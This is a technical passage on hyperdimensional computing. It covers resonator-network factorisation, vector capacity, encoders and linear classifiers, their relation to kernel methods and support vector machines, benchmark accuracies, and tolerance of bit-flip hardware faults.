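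This is why Plate's slower method of reading nested sentences was more accurate. In this example, it requires 110 additional codebook entries, one for each inner record. The top-level vector stays the same length because most of the structure is now stored in the codebook.

Bundling in stages fails in a similar way. Clarkson and colleagues prove that if a program adds vectors one at a time and applies the sign rule after each addition, the result agrees with the first of *r* vectors in a fraction ½ + 1/2ʳ of the components. For ten vectors, the cosine between the result and the first vector is 0.002, far below the noise at 10,000 components. Adding all ten before applying the sign rule once gives a cosine of 0.25.

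Some forgetting is useful when the input never ends, because every item in a plain sum eventually becomes unreadable, even the recent ones. Frady and colleagues analyse a vector whose components are kept between −κ and κ, so that new items gradually overwrite old ones. An item's strength falls to about a third after roughly ⅔κ² further items, or about 600 when κ is 30. Lengthening this span makes the readout less accurate unless the vector has more components.

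### When none of the factors is known

Unbinding requires a known part, but a program may receive the product of a shape, a colour and a position without being given any of the three. With 100 candidates for each, there are a million possible products. At 10,000 components these are easy to tell apart, so the vector determines its factors. But finding them by comparing the vector with every product takes a million comparisons, and storing the products takes 1.25 gigabytes. Adding a fourth factor with 100 candidates raises the storage to 125 gigabytes, according to Kent, Frady and colleagues (2019) in *Resonator Networks outperform optimization methods at solving high-dimensional vector factorization*.

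The usual solution is the resonator network, which *Resonator networks for factoring distributed representations of data structures* (2020) introduced with two examples, searching a binary tree and querying a visual scene. It keeps one estimate for each factor and improves them in turn:

1. Start each estimate as the sign of the sum of all 100 candidates. It is then slightly similar to every one of them.
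2. Multiply the given vector by the current estimates of the second and third factors. If both were right, exactly the first factor would remain.
3. Compute the similarity of the result to each of the 100 candidates for the first factor.
4. Add up those candidates, each weighted by its similarity, and apply the sign rule. This is the new estimate of the first factor.
5. Update the second factor in the same way, using the new estimate of the first, and then the third. Repeat until the estimates stop changing, and clean up.

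If S is the given vector and the columns of the matrix X are the candidates for the first factor, steps 2 to 4 are

Â ← sgn( X Xᵀ (S × B̂ × Ĉ) )

One round computes 300 similarities instead of a million. The network processes many combinations at once because a product of bundles is a bundle of products. But each starting estimate has a cosine of only about 0.08 with the right candidate, so the result of step 2 has a cosine of about 0.08² = 0.0064 with the true first factor. This signal is below the noise, which is 0.01 at 10,000 components. The method works only if successive rounds strengthen the signal faster than they strengthen the noise.

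Kent and colleagues measured how often that happens. They define capacity as the largest number of possible products for which the resonator identifies at least 99% of factors correctly, within one round per thousand possible products. For three factors, the resonator's capacity was about a hundred times that of six standard optimisation methods. In a speed test with 1,500 components and 40 candidates per factor, the resonator solved every problem and the other methods solved about 70%. Those methods steadily reduce an error measure and get stuck on wrong combinations. The resonator's sign rule makes a wrong combination very unlikely to be stable.

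In simulations, capacity grew with the square of D for every number of factors from two to seven. The researchers tried to derive this law but failed, and nobody else has derived it. The law held for random codebooks. Capacity was highest when the codebooks were the same size, and it could fall considerably when one was 10 or 20 times larger than another.

If the law holds, solving a problem with 100 times as many combinations takes ten times as many components. Adding one more factor with 100 candidates multiplies the number of combinations by 100. The number of components needed to tell the products apart grows only with the logarithm of the number of products, so the search reaches its limit long before the representation does.

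### How resonators fail, and attempts to improve them

A resonator is not guaranteed to settle. Kent and colleagues describe three ranges of problem size. In small problems, nearly every run reaches the correct factors. As the problem grows, more runs wander without settling or, less often, repeat a cycle, but those that do settle still reach the correct factors. Failure in this range is therefore visible, unlike failure in clean-up with an overfull record. In very large problems, the network settles again, but on wrong answers. The team tried several changes that would have guaranteed convergence, and all of them made the network worse at finding factors.

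The size of each codebook sets a separate limit. *Coupled Inference in Diffusion Models for Semantic Decomposition* (2026) describes a resonator as several coupled Hopfield networks, which are memories that settle on stored patterns. A Hopfield network breaks down beyond about 0.138 random patterns per component, or 1,380 candidates per factor at 10,000 components. Errors passed between the factors begin to matter earlier, at about 560 candidates per factor, according to the threshold Kent's team found in simulation.

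*Robot Arm Control via Cognitive Map Learners* (2026) reports that resonators also often settle on two factors with all their signs reversed. This failure is harmless once one knows about it. The product is still correct, since (−A) × (−B) = A × B. A program that picks the largest positive cosine will miss both factors, but one that compares absolute values will find them. The paper also tries a modern Hopfield network, which jumps from one candidate solution to another instead of settling.

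*In-memory factorization of holographic perceptual representations* (2022) uses noise to improve the resonator network. It stores the codebooks on memristive crossbars, whose devices return slightly different similarities each time. A deterministic network that enters a cycle stays in it, but this randomness lets the network escape. The design also applies a threshold between steps 3 and 4, so that only the stronger candidates enter the new estimate. Together, these changes let the network search a substantially larger space. The capacity comparison with the ordinary resonator came from software simulations of the design.

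A program can get some of this benefit on an ordinary chip by restarting the search. In a September 2026 study of optically generated hypervectors (*Hypervectors from Optical Disorder*, 2026), the resonator gets up to six attempts of 80 rounds each, and every attempt after the first starts from a sum of the candidates with random signs. The study defines capacity as the problem size at which the resonator solves half the problems, a much easier standard than 99%, so its capacities aren't directly comparable with those of Kent's team.

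*FactorHD* (2025) instead changes the encoding by adding an extra bundled term that makes the factors easier to find. It claims a search time proportional to the number of candidates per class, compared with more than the square of that number for older methods. In its own comparison, the ordinary resonator fails at a million products and the in-memory factoriser drops below 99% accuracy at a trillion, though both limits change with vector length. The method helps only designers who control how the vectors are made, because it can't factor a plain product that lacks the extra term.

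### Does a structure of any size fit?

Binding and bundling always return a vector of the original length, so one vector can encode a structure of any size, but a program may not be able to recover that structure. A vector of 10,000 components, each +1 or −1, holds 10,000 bits. Picking one value out of 1,000 takes about ten bits, so no code could store more than about 1,000 such values in the vector. A record that uses the sign rule reaches a 1% error rate at about 190 values.

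That is enough for the relations in Jackendoff's sentence about the little star, if a program stores them as a flat list of pairs. Mirus, Stewart and Conradt (2020) found such a limit by experiment in *Analyzing the Capacity of Distributed Vector Representations to Encode Spatial Information*. The number of concepts one vector could effectively hold had an upper bound that depended only on its dimension, both for simple bundles and for structures that encode positions in space.

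As a record grows, it becomes harder to recover individual values, but the record can still be compared with others. At 1,000 pairs, a program gets most individual values wrong. Yet two plain-sum records of 1,000 pairs that share half their contents still have a cosine of about 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.01, just as two records of ten pairs would. Clarkson and colleagues prove more generally that the hypervector length needed to estimate the cosine between two sets to a given accuracy doesn't depend on the sizes of the sets. Counting the shared items exactly requires a much greater length, which in their bound grows with the product of the two sizes. An overfull hypervector can therefore still be useful to a classifier, which only needs to compare whole hypervectors.

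## Encoding data and learning a classifier

An HDC classifier needs an encoder that maps similar inputs to similar hypervectors and a way to combine the training examples of each class into one vector.

### One row of a table

A standard dataset lists 150 iris flowers of three species, with four measurements for each. The first row describes a *setosa* flower with sepals 5.1 cm long and 3.5 cm wide and petals 1.4 cm long and 0.2 cm wide. *Margin-Based Training of HDC Classifiers* (Smets, Rachkovskij et al., 2025) describes a common way to encode such a row.

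The program draws a random vector for each feature name. It then converts each measurement to a level from 0 to 100, where 0 is that feature's smallest value in the table and 100 is its largest. The first flower's levels are 22, 63, 7 and 4.

Neighbouring levels should have similar vectors, so the program draws a random vector for level 0 and makes each subsequent level from the previous one by flipping the signs of 50 of the 10,000 components, never flipping the same component twice. Level 100 then differs from level 0 in half the components, which makes the two near-orthogonal. The cosine between two levels' vectors is 1 minus the difference between the levels divided by 100, so levels 22 and 63 have a cosine of 0.59.

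Binding each name to its level and adding the results gives the row's hypervector:

H = SEPAL LENGTH × L₂₂ + SEPAL WIDTH × L₆₃ + PETAL LENGTH × L₇ + PETAL WIDTH × L₄

When two rows are compared, each term matches only the term for the same feature in the other row, and all other pairs of terms add only crosstalk. The cosine between the rows is therefore about the average of the four level similarities. The first flower has a cosine of about 0.93 with the second *setosa* in the table and 0.57 with the first *versicolor*. Smets and colleagues flip twice as many components per level, which makes the two ends of the scale opposites. This changes the cosines to 0.87 and 0.14, keeping their order but widening the gap.

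Crosstalk grows with the number of features. Thomas and colleagues prove that this encoding preserves city-block distance, the sum of the absolute differences over all features. But their proof requires the hypervector length to grow with the fourth power of the number of features, or with the square for a weaker guarantee. They warn that the method may be a problem for data with many features.

The program adds up the hypervectors of each species in a single pass through the training data. The three sums are the prototypes, and the program assigns a new flower to the species whose prototype is most similar to the flower's hypervector.

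The usual next step is to correct mistakes. Suppose a *versicolor* flower is closest to the *virginica* prototype. The program adds the flower's hypervector to the *versicolor* prototype and subtracts it from the *virginica* prototype. It goes through the whole table this way many times. Smets and colleagues keep two copies of each prototype, one with the full sums for corrections and one with only the signs for predictions, and update the second copy after every pass.

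A stricter rule also makes a correction when the answer is right but its margin over the runner-up is too small. With 10,000 components, accuracy on the irises is 92.8% for plain prototypes, 96.1% after corrections and 96.3% with the stricter rule.

### Sequences and projections

Features in a table have names, but the items in a sequence differ mainly in their positions. An encoder can bind each item to a vector for its position or mark the position by permutation. Cumbo, Chicco and colleagues, in *Designing vector-symbolic architectures for biomedical applications* (2026), describe both methods for DNA. With permutation, the triplet ACG becomes

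ρρ(A) + ρ(C) + G

This vector has a cosine of 2/3 with the one for ACT because two of the three terms are the same. Adding the permuted letters therefore suits data in which a near match is meaningful. When only an exact match counts, multiplying them works better, because changing one letter then produces an unrelated vector.

Permuted sums are also convenient for live signals. Thomas and colleagues describe a window that covers the latest *n* items. When a new item arrives, the program subtracts the oldest term, shifts the sum by one place and adds the new item, which takes the same amount of work for any window length. However, both methods compare items position by position, so ACGT and CGTA look unrelated. For long texts, programs usually bundle the products for every run of three or four letters, so the similarity of two texts depends on how many runs they share, wherever those runs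 occur.

Random projection encodes the measurements directly, without names or levels. For each component of the hypervector, the encoder draws one random weight per measurement, computes the weighted sum and keeps its sign. Each component records which side of a random plane the input lies on. Two inputs at an angle of 60° fall on opposite sides of a third of these planes, so their hypervectors disagree in about a third of their components. The error in this estimate doesn't depend on the number of measurements, so Thomas and colleagues suggest the method for inputs with many measurements.

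*Prive-HD* (2020) contrasts level vectors with a simpler rule that multiplies each feature's vector by the measurement itself. The result is a random projection without the sign step. The similarity of two such hypervectors is roughly the inner product of the raw rows, so a linear classifier using them can draw only boundaries it could already draw on the raw measurements. The sign step or the level vectors make curved boundaries possible.

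A designer can also choose a similarity function first and then build an encoder that produces it. A kernel is a similarity function that equals the inner product of two encoded inputs. *Bridging the Gap Between Hyperdimensional Computing and Kernel Methods* (2026) recommends this "top down" approach because it lets HDC draw on decades of statistical research on kernels. The best-known method is random Fourier features. The encoder takes cosines of random weighted sums instead of their signs, and the distribution of the weights determines which kernel the inner products of the hypervectors approximate. This works for kernels that depend only on the difference between two inputs.

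For a codebook with only a few dozen entries, the designer can prescribe every similarity directly, as *Laplace-HDC* (2024) does. *Understanding Hyperdimensional Computing for Parallel Single-Pass Learning* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the necessary formula. If two normally distributed variables have correlation *r*, the average product of their signs is (2/π)·arcsin *r*. To get a cosine of 0.5, the designer draws variables with a correlation of 0.71 and keeps only their signs.

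### What the classifier computes

Write φ(x) for the hypervector of input x, and let the prototype of class *c* be the plain sum of its training examples. The score of a new input is then

⟨P_c, φ(x)⟩ = Σ ⟨φ(xᵢ), φ(x)⟩ = Σ k(xᵢ, x)

where the sums run over the training examples of class *c* and k is the encoder's kernel. The prototype therefore compares the new input with every training example of the class at once and adds up the results.

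For the iris encoding with 50 flips per level, the kernel is known. With *n* features, all scaled to run from 0 to 1,

k(x, x′) ≈ D · (n − Σⱼ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ|)

Because each species has 50 flowers, prototypes trained on the whole table give the highest score to the species whose flowers have the smallest average city-block distance to the new one. A program could compute these averages without hypervectors. Hypervectors make the comparison fast because one inner product per class replaces 50 distances, and a class of a million examples would still need only one.

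Corrections change the weights but not the form. After training, each prototype is a sum of examples in which some count several times and others count negatively:

P_c = Σ aᵢ φ(xᵢ), so the score is Σ aᵢ k(xᵢ, x)

The score is linear in φ(x) for any weights. Smets and colleagues call the encoder an "explicit kernel transformation". An ordinary kernel method never computes the encoded vectors. It computes k between the new input and each training example it has kept, which becomes slow when there are many. HDC computes the vectors themselves, which introduces some noise but allows a simple linear classifier. The idea is older than the field's present name, and Smets and colleagues trace it to conference papers from 1990 and 1991 on recognising sounds and textures.

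When a prototype is reduced to its signs, the score is no longer an exact sum over training examples, but it is still linear in the encoded input, with weights of +1 and −1. *LeHDC* (2022) makes the same point in neural network terms, stating that a binary HDC classifier is equivalent to a single wide layer whose binary weights are the prototypes. *Efficient Hyperdimensional Computing* (2023) shows that the encoder is likewise equivalent to a fully connected layer with integer weights and binary outputs, which the standard method leaves untrained.

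### Exclusive-or

The kernel for the iris table is a sum with one term per feature, so the classifier scores each measurement separately and adds the scores. It can't represent a rule in which one feature's effect on the class depends on the value of another. The smallest such rule is exclusive-or, in which two features each take the value 0 or 1, and the class is "same" if they are equal and "different" if they aren't.

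Let X and Y be the feature names and L₀ and L₁ the two values. The record encoding of the input (a, b) is φ(a, b) = X × Lₐ + Y × L_b. Adding up the two examples of each class gives

φ(0,0) + φ(1,1) = X × L₀ + Y × L₀ + X × L₁ + Y × L₁

φ(0,1) + φ(1,0) = X × L₀ + Y × L₁ + X × L₁ + Y × L₀

These are the same four terms, so the two prototypes are identical. The equality is exact and holds at any length.

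Better training can't help, and correcting the classifier after each mistake would go on forever, because no weight vector *w* can score both "same" inputs above some threshold and both "different" inputs below it. If one did, the two "same" scores would add up to more than twice the threshold and the two "different" scores to less. But both totals are the inner product of *w* with the same vector, so they are equal.

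Binding the features to each other solves this. Each feature has its own value vectors, A₀ and A₁ for the first and B₀ and B₁ for the second, and Aₐ × B_b encodes the input (a, b). The hypervectors for the four possible inputs are then nearly orthogonal. The "same" prototype is A₀ × B₀ + A₁ × B₁, which has a cosine of 0.71 with each of the two hypervectors it sums and about 0 with the other two. Because all four are nearly orthogonal, the classifier can also learn any other labelling of the inputs.

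Giving each feature its own value vectors keeps (0,0) and (1,1) distinct. If both features shared L₀ and L₁, then L₀ × L₀ and L₁ × L₁ would both cancel, and the two inputs would get the same hypervector. This would suit exclusive-or, but no classifier could learn "both features are 1" from that encoding.

Products do not reflect partial matches, so a designer will usually want to keep the single features and add the products. Four features form 6 pairs, 30 features form 435, and the 784 pixels of a small image form 306,936. Rules that involve three features at a time need even more terms.

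The extra terms also make single features harder to read. In a record of K terms and D components, the crosstalk formula gives a correct value a lead of √(D/2K) standard deviations over an unrelated one. For 30 features and 10,000 components, the lead is 12.9 standard deviations without the pairs and 3.3 with them. An encoder that binds all the features into a single product avoids the long sum, but reading one feature then requires knowing all the others or running a resonator network.

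Some encoders capture interactions between features without encoding each one separately. Random Fourier features can approximate the Gaussian kernel, which multiplies the similarities of the separate features instead of adding them. In the exclusive-or problem, let *q* be the similarity of two inputs that differ in one feature. An input then scores 1 + *q*² against its own class and 2*q* against the other. The difference, (1 − *q*)², is positive because *q* is less than 1, so plain prototypes solve the problem.

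Signed random projection fails if the two measurements take the values −1 and +1, because opposite inputs get opposite hypervectors, which cancel when summed and leave both class prototypes at zero. Adding a constant third measurement to every input fixes this.

The sign rule can bring in interactions too. Suppose the program breaks ties in a two-feature record by adding a fixed random vector T before taking signs. For components of +1 and −1,

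sgn(a + b + t) = ½ · (a + b + t − a·b·t)

The last term is a product of the two features, so a linear classifier can learn exclusive-or from the thresholded records but not from the plain sums. The effect is weaker for records with many features. A cosine of *c* between two plain sums becomes about (2/π)·arcsin *c* after thresholding, which is nearly linear in *c* unless *c* is close to 1.

### A limit of plus and minus one

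Thresholding can also destroy information that a linear classifier needs. Three vectors in a plane, 120° apart, have pairwise cosines of −½. Yu and colleagues prove that three vectors of +1s and −1s cannot have these cosines in any dimension. In every position at least two of the three vectors must agree, so the three pairwise products in that position add up to 3 or −1. The average of the three cosines is therefore at least −⅓.

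They turn this into a task that binary prototypes fail. There are three inputs and three labels, and each label tends to go with its own input, but only slightly. With one choice of their parameter, 39% of the examples with a given label come from the matching input and 30% from each of the other two. The sum for label *y* is then proportional to

0.30 · (φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂) + 0.09 · φ_y

Three values of +1 or −1 can't add up to zero, so the first part has a magnitude of at least 0.30 in every component, and adding the second part never changes the sign. All three prototypes are therefore identical after thresholding.

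If the program kept the plain sums, it would preserve the 0.09 and the classifier would pick the best label for each input. The failure therefore comes from reducing the prototypes to signs to save memory. To fix this, Yu and colleagues propose allowing more than two values per component, arranged like positions on a clock face, and measuring similarity by the cosine of the angle between them.

### The relation to support vector machines

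A support vector machine is a standard classifier that looks for the flat boundary with the widest gap between two classes. Zeulin, Galinina and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Margin Hyperdimensional Computing*, derive HDC training from it. With two classes, the decision depends only on which prototype scores higher:

⟨P₊, φ(x)⟩ − ⟨P₋, φ(x)⟩ = ⟨w, φ(x)⟩, with w = P₊ − P₋

This is the decision rule of a linear support vector machine without a constant term. The machine chooses *w* to minimise

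½‖w‖² + C · Σ ζᵢ, subject to yᵢ⟨w, φ(xᵢ)⟩ ≥ 1 − ζᵢ and ζᵢ ≥ 0

where yᵢ is +1 or −1 for the two classes and ζᵢ is the amount by which example *i* falls short of the required margin. A small ‖w‖ means a wide gap, and C sets the penalty for falling short.

The solution has the form w = Σ λᵢ yᵢ φ(xᵢ), with weights λᵢ between 0 and C. Examples far from the boundary get a weight of zero, and the rest are the support vectors. The best prototype for a class is therefore a weighted bundle of its support vectors. Basic HDC bundles every example equally, which is a first guess at the weights. This may not be a bad guess, since in very high dimensions a large share of the examples can be support vectors.

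Zeulin and colleagues present ordinary correction after mistakes as the special case in which C is infinite, so that nothing rewards a wide margin. The match isn't quite exact, because their rule also uses correctly classified examples inside the margin, which ordinary correction ignores. But the derivation explains two weaknesses of ordinary correction. If the encoded classes can be separated, it stops at the first boundary that separates them, even when that boundary almost touches one class. If the classes can't be separated, it may never settle, and accuracy can fall as training continues, whereas the support vector problem always has a best solution.

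It also follows that the classifier doesn't need random vectors. Zeulin and colleagues conclude that the encoder only has to make the classes linearly separable, and that randomness serves a separate purpose, which is to make the vectors tolerant of noise.

### How accurate the classifiers are

Smets and colleagues tested the training methods on 121 small and medium-sized datasets from the University of California, Irvine (UCI) collection. All accuracies below are for binary hypervectors of 10,000 components and binary prototypes.

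| Dataset | Plain prototypes | Corrected | Additive margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 121 | 70.9% | 79.0% | 80.5% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 69.5% | 97.6% | 97.9% |
| MONK-1 | 63.8% | 79.9% | 81.3% |
| Hill-valley | 51.7% | 51.5% | 51.8% |

Most of the gain comes from correcting mistakes. In tic-tac-toe, corrected prototypes classify about 98% of final boards correctly, so a good linear rule exists, but plain bundling does not find it. Thomas and colleagues had warned of this weakness, which bundling shares with other simple statistical methods. In MONK-1, an artificial dataset, the class depends partly on whether two features are equal, as in exclusive-or, and accuracy stops at about 81%. Hill-valley requires telling whether a curve of 100 points has a bump or a dip. No training method does much better than guessing, probably because the encoder compares each point with that point's typical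 values and not with its neighbours.

Correction can also reduce accuracy. On a Hungarian heart-disease dataset, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 78.5% after correction, and requiring a margin restored it to 85.7%.

The previous best HDC classifier on this collection had a mean accuracy of 76.7%. The margin method nearly matches that with only 200 components, at 76.1%, and its accuracy improves very little between 4,000 and 10,000 components. Smets and colleagues acknowledge that the best ordinary classifiers, including random forests, boosted trees and non-linear support vector machines, still do better on the same datasets. Their method also makes as many as 100 passes through the data, so it lacks the single-pass training often described as an advantage of HDC.

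Zeulin and colleagues compared HDC with ordinary classifiers on handwritten digits (MNIST), small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and motion data from smartphones (UCI HAR). They used a variant of random Fourier features to compute hypervectors with 5,000 real-valued components.

| Classifier | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | UCI HAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected prototypes | 96.6% | 85.8% | 93.3% |
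| Large-margin HDC | 97.9% | 88.5% | 94.8% |
| Linear support vector machine, same hypervectors | 98.0% | 89.0% | 94.7% |
| Fully connected neural network | 97.9% | 88.1% | 94.6% |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 97.9% | 90.1% | 93.2% |
| Small convolutional network | 98.6% | 90.2% | 95.6% |

Large-margin HDC matches the support vector machine, as expected if the two solve the same problem, and also matches a fully connected network of moderate size. But its advantage over corrected prototypes may not come entirely from the margin. Large-margin HDC and the support vector machine used a separate classifier for every pair of classes (45 for ten digits), whereas the corrected prototypes were a single set of ten. Zeulin and colleagues found that pairwise training did significantly better than training one classifier per class, so some of the 1.3-point advantage on MNIST probably comes from pairwise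 training.

*THDC* (Dejonghe and Leroux, 2026) trains the codebook as well as the prototypes. The program starts with random vectors for the pixel positions and pixel values, then adjusts these vectors and the prototypes together by backpropagation, the standard training method for neural networks. The sign function has no useful gradient, so the program keeps real-valued copies of the prototypes and adjusts those. It classifies new images the same way as ordinary HDC.

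With only 64 components, the trained model reaches 94.5% on MNIST. At 8,000 components it beats baseline HDC by about 15% on average over three image datasets. One of these, CIFAR-10, contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. The trained model reaches about 48.5% on it, compared with 10% for guessing, though the paper is inconsistent about whether this took 1,000 or 2,000 components. LeHDC, which trains only the prototypes, peaks about 2% lower at 8,000 components. Dejonghe and Leroux say the result isn't competitive with deep neural networks.

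Photographs are hard for this kind of encoder because it binds each pixel to a fixed position. If a cat moves a few pixels to the left, nearly every position holds a different value, and the hypervectors for the two images may have little in common. Training the codebook reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Sorting the colours into 64 bins, with one vector per bin, helped significantly on CIFAR-10, so the choice of encoder matters even when the program learns the vectors.

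Some HDC papers also claim that one example per class is enough to train a classifier. Thomas and colleagues point out that those experiments relied on specialised, hand-crafted features, and they doubt that the encoders alone would make this possible.

### A linear model with random features?

For classification, HDC seems to be no more than a linear classifier on random features. The score is a weighted sum of kernel values, an ordinary support vector machine does equally well on the same hypervectors, and the most accurate versions replace either the simple training or the random codebook with standard machine learning. Thomas and colleagues describe HDC's learning algorithms as "predominantly linear". This connection is useful because kernel theory predicts failures, such as exclusive-or, that the analogy with the brain does not.

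Binding and bundling were meant for more than classification. They let a designer build one vector from whatever facts are available. Cumbo and colleagues encode patients this way. A patient with a diagnosis, a prescription and a laboratory result is represented by the sum of the corresponding bound pairs, and a patient with only a diagnosis is represented by a single pair. The program can compare the two patients without first estimating the missing values.

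The designer still has to choose carefully which vectors to bind and how to weight them. Cumbo and colleagues encode a high result on a blood-sugar test, HbA1c, as a bundle of two bound pairs, one for the test and one for the value. If the patient also has a low creatinine result, the sum contains both tests and both values but doesn't show which value belongs to which test, as with the red circle and the blue square. Binding HBA1C directly to HIGH would solve this. They do warn that a category with many entries can outweigh one with few. If a patient has 50 laboratory results and one diagnosis, the diagnosis contributes only about 2% of the record's similarity to an identical record. A program could still recover the diagnosis from a 10,000-component vector, but it would hardly affect which patients look alike. They advise scaling each category's vector to the same length before adding them.

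An expert in kernels could also write a similarity function for patient records, so hyperdimensional computing mainly makes this comparison more convenient. Unbinding is harder to match because it lets the program retrieve the diagnosis from the patient's hypervector, and the vectors inside an ordinary support vector machine support no comparable operation.

But this advantage depends on the encoder. Random projections have no named parts to unbind, and neither do the random Fourier features that Zeulin and colleagues used to match the neural network. The 64-component model has named positions, but it sums 784 pixels. By the crosstalk formula for random vectors, a correct value would then lead by only 0.2 standard deviations, or 2.5 with 10,000 components. Laplace-HDC keeps a codebook and reports 96.4% on MNIST and 88.7% on Fashion-MNIST, so giving up named parts may not improve accuracy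 much on simple images. However, its prototypes come from gradient training, and a trained prototype may not be readable even if a single record can be unbound.

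## Robustness to hardware faults, noisy inputs and adversarial inputs

Zeulin and colleagues found that an HDC classifier can be accurate without random vectors, so the main remaining reason to use them is noise tolerance. Claims that a classifier tolerates flipped bits, noisy inputs or adversarial inputs each need separate evidence.

### From flipped bits to wrong answers

A hypervector spreads its information evenly across its components. *Hyperdimensional Computing Nanosystem* (2018) notes that a fault in one component is not "contagious", because the others don't depend on it. Engineers sometimes protect the most significant bits of a number more heavily than the rest, but a binary hypervector has no most significant bits, so its memory doesn't need this unequal protection.

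A fault in one component stays in that component under bundling and binding by multiplication, because these operations treat each component separately. In circular convolution, however, every component of the result depends on every component of both inputs, so one fault changes all of them slightly.

If each component of a vector of +1s and −1s flips with probability *p*, the vector's average cosine with the original falls from 1 to 1 − 2*p*. With 30% of the components flipped, the cosine is still 0.4, far above chance, so clean-up against a codebook of random vectors will almost never fail.

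A classifier has a harder task because its prototypes resemble each other. Images of a 3 and an 8 share their black background and several strokes, so their prototypes agree in most components. Let V be the hypervector of the input, P the winning prototype and R the runner-up, all with components of +1 and −1. The margin is

m = cos(V, P) − cos(V, R) = (1/D) · Σ Vᵢ(Pᵢ − Rᵢ)

Wherever P and R agree, the bracket is zero and Vᵢ has no effect. Only the share *q* of components in which they differ affects the decision. Flipping each component of V with probability *p* multiplies the average margin by 1 − 2*p* and adds noise with a standard deviation of

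4 · √( q · p(1 − p) / D )

Suppose the two prototypes closest to the query hypervector V differ in 10% of their 10,000 components, and V's similarity to the closest prototype exceeds its similarity to the second-closest by a margin of 0.02. Of the 1,000 components where the prototypes differ, V then matches the closest in 550 and the second-closest in 450. Flipping a random 10% of V's components reduces the average margin to 0.016, with a standard deviation of 0.0038, so the average margin is 4.2 standard deviations above zero. If the vectors had only 1,000 components in total, with the same initial margin and the same proportion differing, it would be only 1.3 standard deviations above zero.

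Faulty memory usually damages the prototypes instead of the input's hypervector, which is worse. A flip in V at a position where P and R agree changes both similarities equally and cancels out. A flip in P alone doesn't cancel, so all D components matter again and the noise rises to √(8p(1 − p)/D). For the same example, with 10% of the components flipped:

| Components | Location of the flips | Noise in the margin | Lead in standard deviations | Chance that the runner-up wins |
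|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Input's hypervector | 0.0038 | 4.2 | 1 in 80,000 |
| 10,000 | Both prototypes | 0.0085 | 1.9 | 3% |
| 1,000 | Input's hypervector | 0.012 | 1.3 | 9% |
| 1,000 | Both prototypes | 0.027 | 0.6 | 28% |

The classifier can therefore change its answer even when the altered hypervector still has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the original. The lead grows in proportion to the margin but only with the square root of the length, so doubling the margin helps as much as using four times as many components. In *HyperMetric*, Xu, Swaminathan and colleagues train prototypes for error-prone memory to lie further apart, making the distance margin up to 17 times larger.

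Short trained vectors can be robust for the same reason. *A Brain-Inspired Low-Dimensional Computing Classifier for Inference on Tiny Devices* (2022) uses orders of magnitude fewer dimensions than ordinary HDC and reports higher accuracy, with about the same tolerance of random bit errors in the stored class vectors. The paper attributes this tolerance to each bit of the short vectors still mattering equally. By the formula, a vector one hundredth as long also needs ten times the margin to keep the same lead, so training must have separated the classes well. Equal importance and a wide margin don't depend on randomness or thousands of components.

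### Fault-injection experiments

In a fault-injection experiment, researchers flip bits at a chosen rate and measure the loss of accuracy. In *Brain-Inspired Hyperdimensional Computing for Ultra-Efficient Edge AI*, Amrouch, Imani and colleagues (2022) flipped bits in the stored class vectors during classification. They tested error rates from one in a billion to one in ten, vectors of 3,000, 5,000 and 10,000 components, and components of 1, 8 and 16 bits. In three applications, they saw no noticeable loss of accuracy at rates up to one in a million.

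An error rate of one in a million is far below the 10% in the derivation. Ten class vectors with 10,000 components of 16 bits each take up 1.6 million bits, so one or two of them flip at that rate. The team calls this "strong robustness", but the result is modest for 16-bit components.

The number format explains much of the gap. The derivation assumes one-bit components, but flipping the most significant bit of a 16-bit component can change the dot product by 32,768. If a prototype's components are typically around 1,000 in size, a cosine margin of 0.02 corresponds to 200,000 in the dot product, so one such flip can use up about a sixth of the margin. With one-bit components, the same margin corresponds to 200 and a flip changes the dot product by 2, or a hundredth of the margin.

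Amrouch and colleagues found that narrower components tolerate higher error rates, and that shorter vectors generally do too. The second finding is the opposite of what the derivation predicts for one-bit vectors at a fixed margin. Shorter vectors may tolerate more errors because they have fewer top bits, so they are more likely to be undamaged at low error rates.

The program can reduce the effect of errors by masking them, which means setting the corrupted bits to 0, copying the sign bit into them, or setting the whole component to 0. All three methods require hardware that can identify which bits are corrupted. With masking, the classifiers tolerated error rates of one in 100,000, and in some applications one in 10,000, with a 1% loss of accuracy.

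The team also measured how often memory cells fail at lower supply voltages, then injected errors at those rates. Lowering the voltage from 0.8 to 0.6 volts caused no notable loss on four datasets. At 0.5 volts, accuracy fell to 40%, about 50% below normal. This drop is more abrupt than the graceful degradation that HDC's advocates describe, although part of the reason may be that the error rate itself rises steeply at low voltages. Masking restored the accuracy at 0.5 volts and kept the loss negligible at 0.45 volts.

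Errors in comparing hypervectors do less damage. Some chips compare hypervectors inside the memory, block by block, and manufacturing variations cause many blocks to miscount the mismatches slightly. In a simulated language classifier with 7-bit blocks, such errors reduced accuracy by 0.2% with conventional memory cells and 0.8% with a newer, more variable type. Storing five copies and averaging their results reduced the 0.8% loss to 0.3%. The classifier adds up counts from many blocks, so independent errors mostly cancel.

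### Ten times more tolerant than what?

Quanta Magazine reports a claim by Xun Jiao's team that HDC tolerates hardware faults at least ten times better than neural networks, but it does not name the study or the type of network. *Assessing Robustness of Hyperdimensional Computing Against Errors in Associative Memory* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021), which Jiao co-wrote, may be the source of the figure, but this is a guess. Jiao also worked on the masking experiments, which Amrouch and colleagues summarise as an improvement of more than an order of magnitude. That improvement is over HDC without masking, so it does not support a claim about neural networks.

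Jiao's own papers are more cautious than the magazine article. *ScaleHD* (Zhang, Imani and Jiao) says that nobody had systematically studied the robustness of HDC models. *Robust Hyperdimensional Computing Against Cyber Attacks and Hardware Errors* (Ma, Zhang and Jiao, 2023), a survey published three months before the article, says that HDC is vulnerable to memory failures and attacks "just like" deep neural networks.

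How well HDC tolerates bit flips compared with a neural network depends heavily on the number format. *HW/SW Co-design for Reliable TCAM-based In-memory Brain-inspired Hyperdimensional Computing* (2022) points out that one flipped bit barely affects a hypervector but can drastically change an ordinary binary number. When a binary HDC model is compared with a neural network that has floating-point weights, the test partly measures this difference. Storing the HDC model in floating point removes much of its advantage, as *MIMHD* (2021) acknowledges, because a flip in the sign or exponent can change a value enormously.

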